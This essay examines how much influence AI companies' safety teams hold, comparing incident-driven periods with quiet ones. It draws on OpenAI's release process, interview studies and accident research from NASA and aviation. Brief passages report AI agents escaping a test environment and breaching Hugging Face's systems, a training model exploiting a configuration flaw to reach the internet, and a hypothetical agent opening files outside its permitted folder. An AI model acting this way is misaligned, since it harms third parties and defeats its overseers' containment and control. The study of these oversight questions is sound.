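# How the influence of safety teams inside AI companies changes between incidents and quiet periods

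## What are AI companies' safety teams, and what counts as influence?

An AI company's safety teams are the staff whose main task is to assess or reduce the risks of the company's models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have all employed such staff, under many names. Some research how to make a model follow human intentions, some test whether it could help someone build a weapon, and some write the rules on what customers may do with it. Their companies compete to release new models, and an executive outside the team usually makes the final decision on a release. What safety teams achieve therefore depends on their influence, meaning how much they change what the company would otherwise have done.

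People often expect safety teams to gain influence after an incident and lose it during quiet periods. Checking this takes some groundwork, because it is easy to claim that a team has influence but hard for outsiders to see whether it does.

### The kinds of safety staff

Alignment researchers study how to make models reliably do what people intend, and how to notice when they do not. In an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris summit of February 2025, OpenAI (2025) listed alignment researchers alongside its Preparedness team, which evaluates dangerous capabilities, meaning the harm a model could do if misused or acting on its own. In December 2025 the company advertised for someone to lead that work (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows*, 2025). Evaluators also use outside testers. More than 100 external red teamers (people who attack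 a system to find its flaws) worked on GPT-4o before its launch, according to OpenAI's submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

Security staff protect the model from theft and build the sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, in which models train. Their work used to be fairly separate from research on model behaviour, but it is less so now that models try to escape. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models attack it.

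Product-policy staff define what users may do, monitor use of the product and act against abuse. OpenAI calls this platform safety. At larger and older firms such as Microsoft and Google, responsible-AI staff do related work on fairness, privacy, harmful content and similar matters, often working closely with a particular product team. Risk officers are more like a bank's compliance staff. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European law, and the people who may propose changes to it include a chief compliance officer, a chief information security officer and the general counsel.

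The names of safety teams change over time. In the first version of its safety rules, OpenAI (2023) named teams for Preparedness, Safety Systems, Security, Superalignment (the control of future systems far more capable than people) and Policy Research. Its 2025 list divides the work differently. Comparing a company across years therefore requires tracking tasks and people, because the work can continue after a team's name disappears.

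### How OpenAI decides on a release

OpenAI has published its decision process in unusual detail, mainly in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. By August the company was rewriting it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's handling of Astra, a model it was preparing to release that summer, shows how the rules work.

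The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and some powerful agents (models that act on their own over many steps) that only its employees use. Staff first run automated tests for three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. They use the strongest settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker might get past the refusals. Then they compare the results with two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical threshold opens an unprecedented route to such harm.

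According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said preliminary evidence meant it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model before release.

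The test results go in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI describes as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, and can ask for deeper study by experts or outside evaluators. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report on the planned protections and the risk that would remain. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the protections insufficient and propose stronger ones. OpenAI wants the group's proposals to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

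The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership may also decide without the group, which in OpenAI's words "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair. The board's Safety and Security Committee, which sits above both leadership and the group, sees how the process runs and can review decisions and require reports. The text gives the full board the power to reverse a decision, though commitments to state attorneys general add legal backing to the committee's role.

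On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. The finding affects development as well as release, because version 2 requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards of a matching standard.

OpenAI has since added checks at earlier points. Its November account describes three stages (research, use by employees, and release to the public), with a safety review required before moving from one to the next. The account is less specific about who conducts that review. Determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so it is unclear how many reach the group.

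### Five observable parts of influence

Influence as defined above involves comparing a company with a hypothetical version of itself that has no safety team, which nobody can observe. People can at least partly observe five things that tend to go with influence: the team's formal authority, its resources, whom it reports to, how early the company consults it, and whether its objections change outcomes.

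Formal authority is a written right to decide, approve or stop something. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has some of this authority. It decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear, and it approves the harm scenarios that the tests are based on. It cannot stop a release, and it can only make recommendations about changes to the framework, so leadership controls the rules that give the group its role. Other companies divide these powers differently.

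Resources are people and computing power. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the compute overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI is giving up computing power for safety, but the figure doesn't show whether the safety staff control that computing power or could keep it in a tighter year.

A team's reporting line is the chain of managers it answers to, who set its budget, pay and promotions. An evaluator whose promotion depends on the head of product has a reason to soften bad news about a product.

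Timing matters because fewer remedies remain as a model nears release. Staff who see the training plan can ask for different training, rather than for a filter or a delay a week before launch. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. When it was published, OpenAI was still writing the framework that would make this a rule.

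Changed outcomes are the closest measure of influence. In August 2026, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that people whose training runs fell short of the new requirements were "unable to proceed with their workloads" until the runs met them (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). Such delays matter to researchers with deadlines, but executives who had just lived through a security breach might have stopped the same work without any urging from safety staff. Outcomes can also understate a team's influence. Engineers who know what the evaluators will object to may fix it beforehand, so a very effective team may have few objections on record.

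The five need not change together. In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a company's chatbot gives a user dangerous instructions, and the company reorganises its evaluation team after the bad press.

| Part of influence | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Formal authority | Advice only | Written right to delay a release by 14 days |
| Resources | 20 people, 1% of computing power | 30 people, 2% of computing power |
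| Reporting line | Chief scientist | Head of product |
| Point of consultation | Planning of the training run | Ten days before release |
| Objections that changed the outcome | 6 of 10 in a year | 3 of 10 in a year |

The company's announcement that it had strengthened the team and a resigning member's complaint that it had weakened the team could both be true. On these numbers, the resigning member has the better case, because a right to delay gives the team little influence when it receives the model already finished and the manager who sets its pay is also responsible for the launch date.

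### Dissolved teams and new committees

Reorganisations attract attention because they are visible, but alone they are poor evidence of a safety team's influence. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team the month before and moved senior members to other teams to handle areas such as cyber and biological threats. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), saying that the team still existed and that strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin (2026) added the denial to her story, *OpenAI preparedness team*, whose page has one title in which OpenAI "split up the team" and another in which the matter is in dispute.

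The two accounts may well describe the same organisation chart. Specialists who move next to the engineers building a model can hear about problems sooner and win small changes that a central team would have missed. They can also lose a shared budget and a leader who speaks for all of them in launch decisions. To tell which has happened, one would need to know who now writes the Capabilities Reports, how much computing power those people have and whether release plans still change after they report.

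A new committee also may not give safety staff more influence. When OpenAI created the Safety Advisory Group in 2023, it gave safety findings a fixed route to the top of the company, and under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework employees can ask for summaries of the group's recommendations. These are gains of some kind, but a company can set up such a group, appoint all its members and leave every decision with the people who made it before. A committee may even delay objections if staff who used to take them directly to an executive must now wait for a meeting.

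### Incidents, near misses and quiet periods

An incident is an event, known to the company's leaders, in which a model or its use caused serious harm or plainly could have. A clear example occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's disclosure, a research model in training exploited a configuration flaw on 20 September 2026 and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. A near miss counts as an incident only if it reaches the company's leaders, as this one did. A near miss that stays in an engineer's log does not change who has a say in the next release.

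A quiet period is a stretch in which no incident commands the leaders' attention, whether or not risk is low. The definition refers to attention because attention might plausibly change budgets and authority. Risk can rise during a quiet period because models continue to gain capabilities. Whether an incident gets attention also depends on whether anyone is looking for it, so a company that cuts its monitoring will seem quieter for a time. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic said it had found evidence of its own models breaching real systems during evaluations, according to Free Press Journal. Those breaches had already happened, but Anthropic reported them only after its competitor's disclosure.

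A count of incidents is a weak measure of risk because it rises when models misbehave more, when staff look harder, or when somebody widens the definition. In the lawsuit covered in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A narrower definition would produce a smaller number even if the models behaved the same way.

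### Limits of the public record

News coverage of safety teams focuses on departures and dissolutions. A resignation gives reporters a date, a name and often a letter, but an evaluator who persuades a colleague to retrain a model gives them nothing to report. People who rely on news coverage will therefore overestimate how often safety teams lose internal disputes.

The stories that do appear are often disputed. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to Financial Express, OpenAI said that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The researchers denied mishandling information outside established procedures, and wrote in a letter that the dismissals had left their former colleagues afraid to speak. Outsiders cannot settle who is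 right because they have no access to the investigation. If the fear is as widespread as the researchers claim, it would reduce the influence of the remaining staff whether or not the dismissals were justified.

Most of the remaining evidence comes from the companies themselves. Their documents are fairly good evidence of formal authority, since a firm has little to gain from publishing that its safety group cannot block a decision. They are much weaker evidence of what resources safety teams have and whether they change outcomes. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases but not the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, so outsiders cannot routinely check whether leadership followed it. The companies' opponents in court have their own reasons to present evidence selectively. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's culture puts growth and speed before safety, but this has not yet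 been proven.

Embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work within the company, could narrow the gap. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, published its terms, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's staff may publish what they learn in conversation with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or they can establish it independently. These conversations are also the most likely way for an evaluator to learn that a manager had dismissed an objection. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

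## How does a safety team win decisions it does not control?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can advise against a release, but the chief executive decides. The company's leadership also controls the resources for carrying out its safety rules, according to a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). A team in this position has no written right to change decisions, so it relies mostly on informal influence, which comes from expertise, trust, useful tools or allies.

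Safety professionals in other industries have had this problem for about a century. Provan, Dekker and Rae (2017), in *Bureaucracy, influence and beliefs*, reviewed more than 100 publications and found 25 factors that shape the role. They also described four ways safety professionals deal with the rest of an organisation: challenging decisions, using authority, building alliances and exerting influence through relationships. They found little field research to draw on, so their review is more useful as a list of possible sources of influence than as evidence of which ones work. Students later interviewed practising safety professionals for *A qualitative survey of factors shaping the role of a safety professional* and found all 25 factors in real workplaces.

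### Interviews inside technology companies

Most research on AI companies' own staff concerns responsible-AI work. Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021). The interviewees included engineers, lawyers and product managers, but the researchers excluded people who only did research. Fourteen interviewees worked only on responsible AI, and 11 volunteered for it on top of their official jobs.

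For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. They approached more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements, so the study may be missing people who had serious disputes with their employers. Both studies rely on staff accounts of launch decisions, because neither group of researchers sat in on any.

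Newer work has not filled the gap for staff who test the most capable models. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025 and found that responsible-AI work had become more professional and routine, while support from employers remained uneven. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that far less is known about how companies decide to use a model internally than about how they release one. Published interviews with safety staff at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind seem to be rare, if any exist. What follows therefore applies to those teams only by imperfect analogy. OpenAI's evaluators, for instance, have a published framework to support them, but most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed had nothing like it.

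### Scarce expertise

A product manager cannot tell from using a chatbot whether it would help a trained chemist make a nerve agent, and has to ask someone who can. When few people can answer such a question, they have some influence over the decision.

Managers seem to respond to expert argument. The Safety and Health Innovation Network's *Role of Occupational Health and Safety (OHS) Professionals* (2026), a review of research on workplace safety staff, describes an Australian study by Madigan and colleagues that asked managers which of these professionals' tactics worked. The managers rated reasoned persuasion the most effective, and personal appeals and references to rules among the least effective.

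Expertise has less effect on managers who do not think they have anything to ask. A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) calls such employees "non-champions" and notes that most earlier research concentrated on champions of responsible AI.

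Managers who do ask for advice may not act on it. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. According to Hasle and Sørensen, whose work the safety review summarises, one reason is that managers resist solutions that disrupt production, however good the evidence.

Experienced advisers present their findings in terms product teams already care about. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees, Kate, very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and told teams she was there to help them make a better product. Another, Dave, found out who had the most influence in a team before deciding whom to invite to his presentations.

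This approach works less well when a danger does not make the product worse for its users. James, an intern at a company that earned its money from user engagement, had to look for proof that the company would lose more by leaving harmful activity alone than by restricting it, and he saw none during his time there. A safety team worried about a model that could help with a cyberattack might struggle in the same way, since customers may want the feature that worries the team.

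A team can build expertise in a quiet period, and largely has to, because nobody can recruit and train a group of evaluators in the week after a breach. An incident may then increase demand for that expertise.

### Tools and measurements

Managers have to seek out expert advice each time they want it, but a tool they use routinely can bring a safety team's judgement into meetings the team does not attend.

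The best evidence comes from banking. *How experts gain influence* (Mikes, Hall and Millo, 2013) compares the risk-management groups of two British banks, which it calls Saxon and Anglo. The groups had equal influence in theory, but in practice Saxon's did important work throughout the bank, while Anglo's had little visibility outside its own specialities. Saxon's risk managers looked for problems their methods could address and built tools such as quarterly risk reports. They included business managers' insights and made sure everyone could understand the results, but they kept control of the tools' design. Anglo's group did only some of these things well.

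*How do risk managers become influential?* (2014), by the same three researchers, draws on five years of study at two British banks. It describes how risk managers adopted, used and reworked tools, and argues that earlier research had paid too much attention to formal structures and personal connections. The study's length is a strength, because most work on advisers captures a single moment. But two banks are a small sample, and the causation could be reversed, since managers may use a report because its makers already have influence.

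Responsible-AI staff have found tools harder to establish. Some of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed built automated tests and made them as easy to use as possible so that product teams would adopt them. When one interviewee recommended fairness toolkits, engineers asked him what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and often there was no clear answer. Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed said the lack of suitable measures was among their biggest challenges. Some thought misleading measures were a greater threat than missing ones.

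Frontier evaluators are better placed in this respect. OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds give engineers some idea of how much is too much, though applying them takes judgement. The thresholds also apply whether or not the product team likes the evaluators.

A company can adopt such measurements without an incident, but an incident they failed to predict can discredit them. *Risk Management the Revealing Hand* (Kaplan and Mikes, 2016) describes how almost all financial risk models failed to signal the huge losses of the global financial crisis, which led to a general loss of confidence in quantitative risk managers. If evaluators declared a model safe and it then caused serious harm, they could lose influence just as their company began to take safety more seriously. Evaluators who had reported a test's limits beforehand would probably be in a better position.

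### A fixed place in the launch process

If a company requires a safety review before every launch, the safety team does not need an invitation to give its view. The requirement is a modest form of formal authority, since the team has a right to be heard even when it cannot make the decision.

The value of a review depends on when it happens. The ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed had good experiences when product teams consulted them while a product was still an idea. But product teams often came to them after training a model, shortly before release. Sam, a former employee of a large technology company, said nobody opposed her suggestions, but teams under pressure to launch might say they had no time for them. Gabriel, another interviewee, thought involving ethics workers early would prevent most of the anger that late objections caused.

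Incidents often prompt companies to act. According to Rakova and colleagues, most organisations were reactive, and the most common incentives were catastrophic media coverage and the media's declining tolerance. But their interviews also include companies that acted without any public harm. In several organisations, volunteers investigated possible bias in models headed for release, and their results led the company to set up a full-time team. The volunteers had, in effect, found a near miss and shown it to people with budgets. A safety team can do the same in a quiet period if it has access to models before release and someone is willing to read its findings.

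Once a review is part of the process, it can continue without further incidents, but its effect on decisions may fade. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) is based on monthly interviews with 12 safety professionals over six months and more than 240 hours of observing their work. The professionals were often unable to state an objective for their tasks. Line managers' objectives took priority over their advice, and the researchers found no work directed at reducing the risks to workers. A company could likewise keep its safety review and complete all the paperwork without changing its release plans.

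Relying on the rules can also reduce goodwill. In *Benefactor or burden*, Provan, Dekker and Rae (2018) interviewed 13 senior safety professionals in one large organisation and found a trade-off between relationships and authority. According to the Safety and Health Innovation Network review, these professionals could make managers comply by citing laws and policies, but believed this damaged relationships and would weaken their influence in the long run. A safety team with a right to review every launch therefore still has to choose which launches to dispute.

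Some people want advisers to have stronger rights. At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held at a machine-learning conference, 13 groups discussed an imaginary AI company. Several recommended that people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, be able to veto AI systems without being overruled. The participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, so their support is weak evidence of what executives would accept, but it does suggest that people who know the work don't consider persuasion enough.

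### A sponsor among the executives

Safety staff who lack authority often rely on colleagues who have it. According to the Safety and Health Innovation Network review, Daudigeos studied a large French construction company and found that its safety professionals cultivated colleagues in senior or key positions. These relationships got them into discussions of purchasing and design that they could not otherwise have influenced. Many safety professionals lack such access. In a separate French survey, 44% of the safety professionals who responded were excluded from management committees.

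In a technology company, a senior sponsor can take responsibility for a delay that a junior employee could not defend. Morgan, a former ethics worker whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, said that sometimes no vice president would speak up for the team when it got in the way of a launch. Morgan saw no incentive for people at the top to do so. Several people told Rakova and colleagues that their seniority was the reason others listened to their concerns, which suggests that others might have ignored the same concerns from junior staff.

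An incident gives executives a reason to sponsor safety work, but staff can sometimes persuade them with a hypothetical one. Some people interviewed by Rakova and colleagues asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. In a few companies, employees campaigned internally and persuaded leaders to make responsible AI a company-wide priority, after which resources were sometimes easier to get.

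A safety team may lose its sponsor's support after an incident. An executive who pressed for a release that went wrong has a reason to play down earlier warnings about it, and one who loses their job over it can no longer help the team.

### What happens when the person leaves

The studies offer some evidence that influence that depends on one person ends when that person leaves, but none tests this directly.

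The closest evidence on what happens when a team loses its sponsor concerns reorganisations. James had three managers during a three-month internship and could not access knowledge that would have helped him avoid repeating old projects. Ali and colleagues suggest that frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships ethics workers depended on. This seems likely, but an intern has little influence to lose, and the researchers did not compare the same team's results before and after it lost a sponsor. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed had left their organisations by October 2020, but the study does not follow what became of their projects.

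The wider literature has the same weakness. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies, of which 106 used interviews, three used contextual inquiry (observing and questioning people as they work), and two ran controlled experiments. The reviewers call for more research that follows organisations over time.

A safety team probably benefits a great deal when a sponsor's support takes a form that outlasts the sponsor. If an executive phones the head of product whenever the evaluators are worried, that help ends when the executive leaves, without the successor having to decide anything. If the executive instead makes the evaluators' report a condition of launch, the successor would have to abolish the requirement, and other people might notice and object. The full-time teams that grew out of volunteers' investigations can also last, because a team with its own budget can replace a member who leaves.

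So the claim is more convincing for influence that consists of trust and favours than for cases where somebody has turned that trust into a tool, a team or a required step. Even in those cases, a successor who dislikes the work can underfund it or ignore its results.

### The threat of resignation

A specialist who would be hard to replace can threaten to resign if a launch goes ahead. The threat works only if managers believe it and care about the loss, and the specialist can carry it out only once. None of the studies measured how often such threats change decisions, and successful threats seldom become public.

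A public resignation can alert journalists, regulators and customers to a dispute inside the company, but the safety team loses a colleague who understood the models and knew whom to persuade. If the strongest objectors keep leaving, the remaining team will tend to object less.

Dave started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He came to expect that he would be the one to discover a serious problem around the time of a launch and would have to become a whistleblower without protections. He left before that happened. The company lost the founder of its ethics work, and Ali and colleagues report no public attention or policy change as a result.

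Leaving is sometimes the better choice. Ali and colleagues discuss the worry that companies employ ethics staff for show. In *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020) similarly warn that ethicists may end up in an advisory role "without real say". An employee whom managers routinely ignore gives up little influence by leaving, and may do more good by explaining why they left. Someone who wins half of their arguments would give up much more. Employees may also refuse to take part in work they think is wrong, whatever effect their departure has.

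Publicity about a prominent departure informs outsiders, but it can also give other employees a reason to be careful. Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines, as evidence of the risks that people from marginalised backgrounds take in this field.

Safety staff can threaten to resign at any time, but the threat is probably more effective shortly after an incident, when the company needs its specialists and wants to show that it takes safety seriously. In a quiet period, managers may find it easier to let them leave.

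### Speaking in public

Employees can also take a dispute outside the company without resigning first. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recounts that in 2024, current and former employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter calling for a right to warn the public about advanced AI. A manager who expects a warning to become public has a reason to answer it, so the possibility that staff will speak out can affect decisions even when nobody does.

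Using this power is risky. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that over 90% of the whistleblowers it examined were insiders, and that roughly 80% of those were mid-level employees or executives. Only 13% reported anonymously. They tended to turn to more independent, outside bodies as the process went on. Whistleblowing harmed career prospects in 43–57% of cases, and four people received death threats. Thirty cases cannot show how often whistleblowing succeeds, and any such collection omits cases that never came to light. But the figures explain why an employee might hesitate, and managers feel less pressure from a threat that few people dare to carry out. A company's response also affects whether anyone else speaks up, so the disputed dismissals at OpenAI matter beyond the three researchers involved.

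Some organisations give staff a way to press a disagreement before they have to choose between staying silent and going to the press. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) distinguishes channels that only inform leaders of a concern from those that oblige them to try to resolve it. Its main example of the second kind is a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission procedure that lets an employee raise a technical disagreement and appeal against the final decision.

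Safety staff can also build a public reputation without accusing their employer. The safety professionals in Daudigeos's study kept in touch with regulators, professional bodies and their counterparts at competing firms, whose support gave their ideas more weight inside the company. An AI evaluator could gain similar standing by publishing methods that other companies adopt. Building that standing takes years but doesn't require an incident. It can outlast the departure of a friendly executive, but evaluators who change jobs take much of it with them.

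## Why might quiet periods weaken a safety team?

Much of a safety team's informal influence depends on managers wanting something from it, such as an answer, a tool or protection from bad publicity. They may want these things less in a quiet period. Accident researchers have described several ways this can happen, mostly in spaceflight, aviation and industrial plants. They often call the result drift, a gradual loosening of safety practice through small steps that each seem reasonable.

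### Prevention earns little credit

Suppose evaluators find that a new model can help people write malicious software, and the company spends three weeks fixing the problem. When managers set the next budget, they can see the delay in the project plan, but they can only guess how many attacks the fix prevented. After two years without an incident, someone may ask why the safety team needs so many people.

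Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, studied why most companies gain little from improvement methods such as lean production. They concluded that the cause was how a new effort interacts with the economic, social and psychological structures around it, and that the choice of method mattered little. They were writing about process improvement, but the problem in their title is probably worse for a safety team, because a team that prevents a rare disaster can't show its effect by counting, as a factory can by comparing defects before and after a change.

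In *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, Marais and Leveson describe how a safety programme that reduces incidents tends to make people less aware of danger. Because the organisation seems safer, managers then tend to move money from safety to performance, and the stretched system develops new risks. They suggest that industries where disasters are already extremely rare may even need to tolerate some errors and incidents to keep people alert. This is a doubtful lesson for AI companies, because their staff can provoke failures in testing and learn from those.

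### Deadlines give constant feedback

A product manager knows within a day that a launch has slipped, but nobody finds out that quickly when the chance of a serious accident has doubled. The psychologist James Reason and the engineer Jens Rasmussen both made the tension between production and safety central to their accounts of accidents. *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis for NASA's Constellation* (Dulac, Owens and colleagues, 2007) describes the same temptation to neglect safety in spacecraft development, where the effects take longer to appear than cost or schedule problems.

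During a quiet period, shortening one safety review can make a manager more likely to shorten the next. A manager under pressure shortens a review, and the product launches on time. No accident follows, perhaps for years, because most shortcuts do not cause one. The manager concludes that the longer review was unnecessary and shortens the next one too.

Warnings also depend on people passing them on. Marais and Leveson write that reports of near-collisions tripled when the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave pilots immunity for reporting them, then fell to about a sixth when it withdrew the immunity. The number of actual near-collisions presumably changed much less. A company that makes awkward reports unwelcome can create a quiet period in the same way, perhaps without its managers realising.

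Managers may misjudge the cost of safety work as well. Dulac and colleagues simulated the development of NASA's new spacecraft and found that enforcing the schedule very aggressively changed the completion time by less than 2% but made the spacecraft much less safe. Giving safety work high priority reduced costs because engineers had less to redo. The savings depend on how much rework early safety analysis prevents. An AI company might save less, since adding a filter just before launch can be cheaper than retraining the model, though the filter may also work less well.

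### Exceptions become normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger and called the process she found the normalisation of deviance. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises her account. Engineers openly recorded erosion of the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, but each safe return seemed to confirm that the erosion was acceptable. Over time, managers no longer had to show that a launch was safe and could instead expect anyone urging caution to prove that it was unsafe. In Vaughan's account, this happened without recklessness or dishonesty, because the engineers and managers who approved the launch sincerely believed it was safe.

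A similar process at an AI company might begin with an agent that sometimes opens files outside the folder it has permission to use. The safety team allows this for one release because the files contain nothing sensitive. The next model does it more often, but staff compare it with the previous model rather than with the original rule. A year later, an evaluator who wants to enforce the rule has to explain why behaviour the company accepted twice suddenly matters. The team's objection now carries less weight, even though the team kept its formal authority and agreed to each step.

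In *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture*, Leveson, Barrett and colleagues (2005) criticize Vaughan's theory for oversimplifying the engineering and offering little practical guidance. The criticism has merit, because no complex system behaves exactly as its designers expected and engineers have to accept some anomalies. The theory is better for explaining a bad decision after an accident than for helping an evaluator decide which anomalies to refuse.

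### Near misses look like successes

*How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures. Managers judge a near miss by its outcome, count it as a success and feel safer, even though the statistical risk has not fallen.

*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) defines near misses as good outcomes that depended on chance, and considers situations including a hurricane and an oil rig threatened by a dangerous storm. Its main finding, quoted by the security writer Schneier (2015) in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, is that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger next time and make riskier decisions. The paper also explains when near misses lead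 people to act instead. If interpretation matters this much, whoever writes the first account of a near miss has some influence over how the company responds.

In September 2026, an OpenAI model in training gained limited internet access. Staff could have treated this near miss as a warning or as evidence that the remaining protections had worked. OpenAI halted training, but the much more serious Hugging Face breach had happened only two months earlier. In a quieter year, the same event might have received less attention.

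### Experienced staff leave

Working on a safety team becomes less appealing when its work earns little credit and its objections carry less weight each year. The most experienced members often leave first, since they can most easily find other jobs, and they take their knowledge of why rules exist with them. A new manager may know that a test is slow but not what failure led someone to introduce it.

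Leveson and colleagues built an early model of NASA's safety culture in which the safety organisation's status affects its morale, its influence and its ability to hire capable people. Better recruits bring more experience and learn faster. A loss of status therefore leads to weaker staff and weaker analysis, which reduce the organisation's status further.

Dulac and colleagues interviewed 44 NASA employees for their 2007 report. Many said that when managers assign highly regarded people to a problem, other employees conclude that it is important. Many also agreed that safety careers had lost prestige by the time the shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003. Some partly blamed the safety staff for often pointing out problems without offering solutions. A safety team can thus contribute to its own decline, a factor that accounts of executives neglecting safety tend to omit.

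### A simulation of NASA's technical authority

NASA strengthened its safety organisation after the Challenger accident, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) later found only "the vestiges of a once robust systems safety program". NASA then planned an Independent Technical Authority, a group of senior engineers with the power to approve technical requirements and any changes to them. Their separate managers and budget shielded them from programme managers who wanted to keep to a schedule.

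*Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) simulates how the new authority might fare. It uses system dynamics, which models an organisation as a set of quantities that affect one another over time. These effects can form reinforcing loops, which amplify a change, or balancing loops, which counteract it. Delays make it hard for people inside the system to connect causes with effects.

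The model had nine linked parts: technical risk, the ageing and maintenance of the shuttle, the launch rate, managers' view of the programme's success, the resources for safety, the number and skill of safety staff, the quality of their work, how NASA learned from incidents, and the authority. The variables for the authority included its formal power, its prestige, its members' workload and training, the quality of the safety analyses it received, and its ability to attract respected engineers.

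Several loops connected these parts:

- Successful launches raised expectations, which led to pressure for more launches and less attention to safety.
- Fixing problems made people complacent, so safety work declined and risk rose unnoticed. Safety work also delayed launches, which gave managers another reason to reduce it.
- Prestige helped the authority recruit excellent engineers, and their work maintained its prestige.
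- More incidents at first led the authority to investigate more. Beyond a certain workload its staff cut corners, which led to poor fixes and still more incidents.

The researchers ran the model 200 times over about 1,000 simulated months, randomly varying the authority's parameters by up to 30% in either direction. In more than 75% of the runs, the authority quickly gained as much credibility as the model allowed, then slowly lost some of it as managers came to see safety as a solved problem and moved resources to more urgent work. The decline eventually levelled off, and risk stayed low for a long time.

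In the other runs, the authority rose just as quickly and then collapsed. In these runs, it had too few resources or staff, too little support, or no power over operational decisions. Once its credibility fell past a tipping point, the reinforcing loops worked against it.

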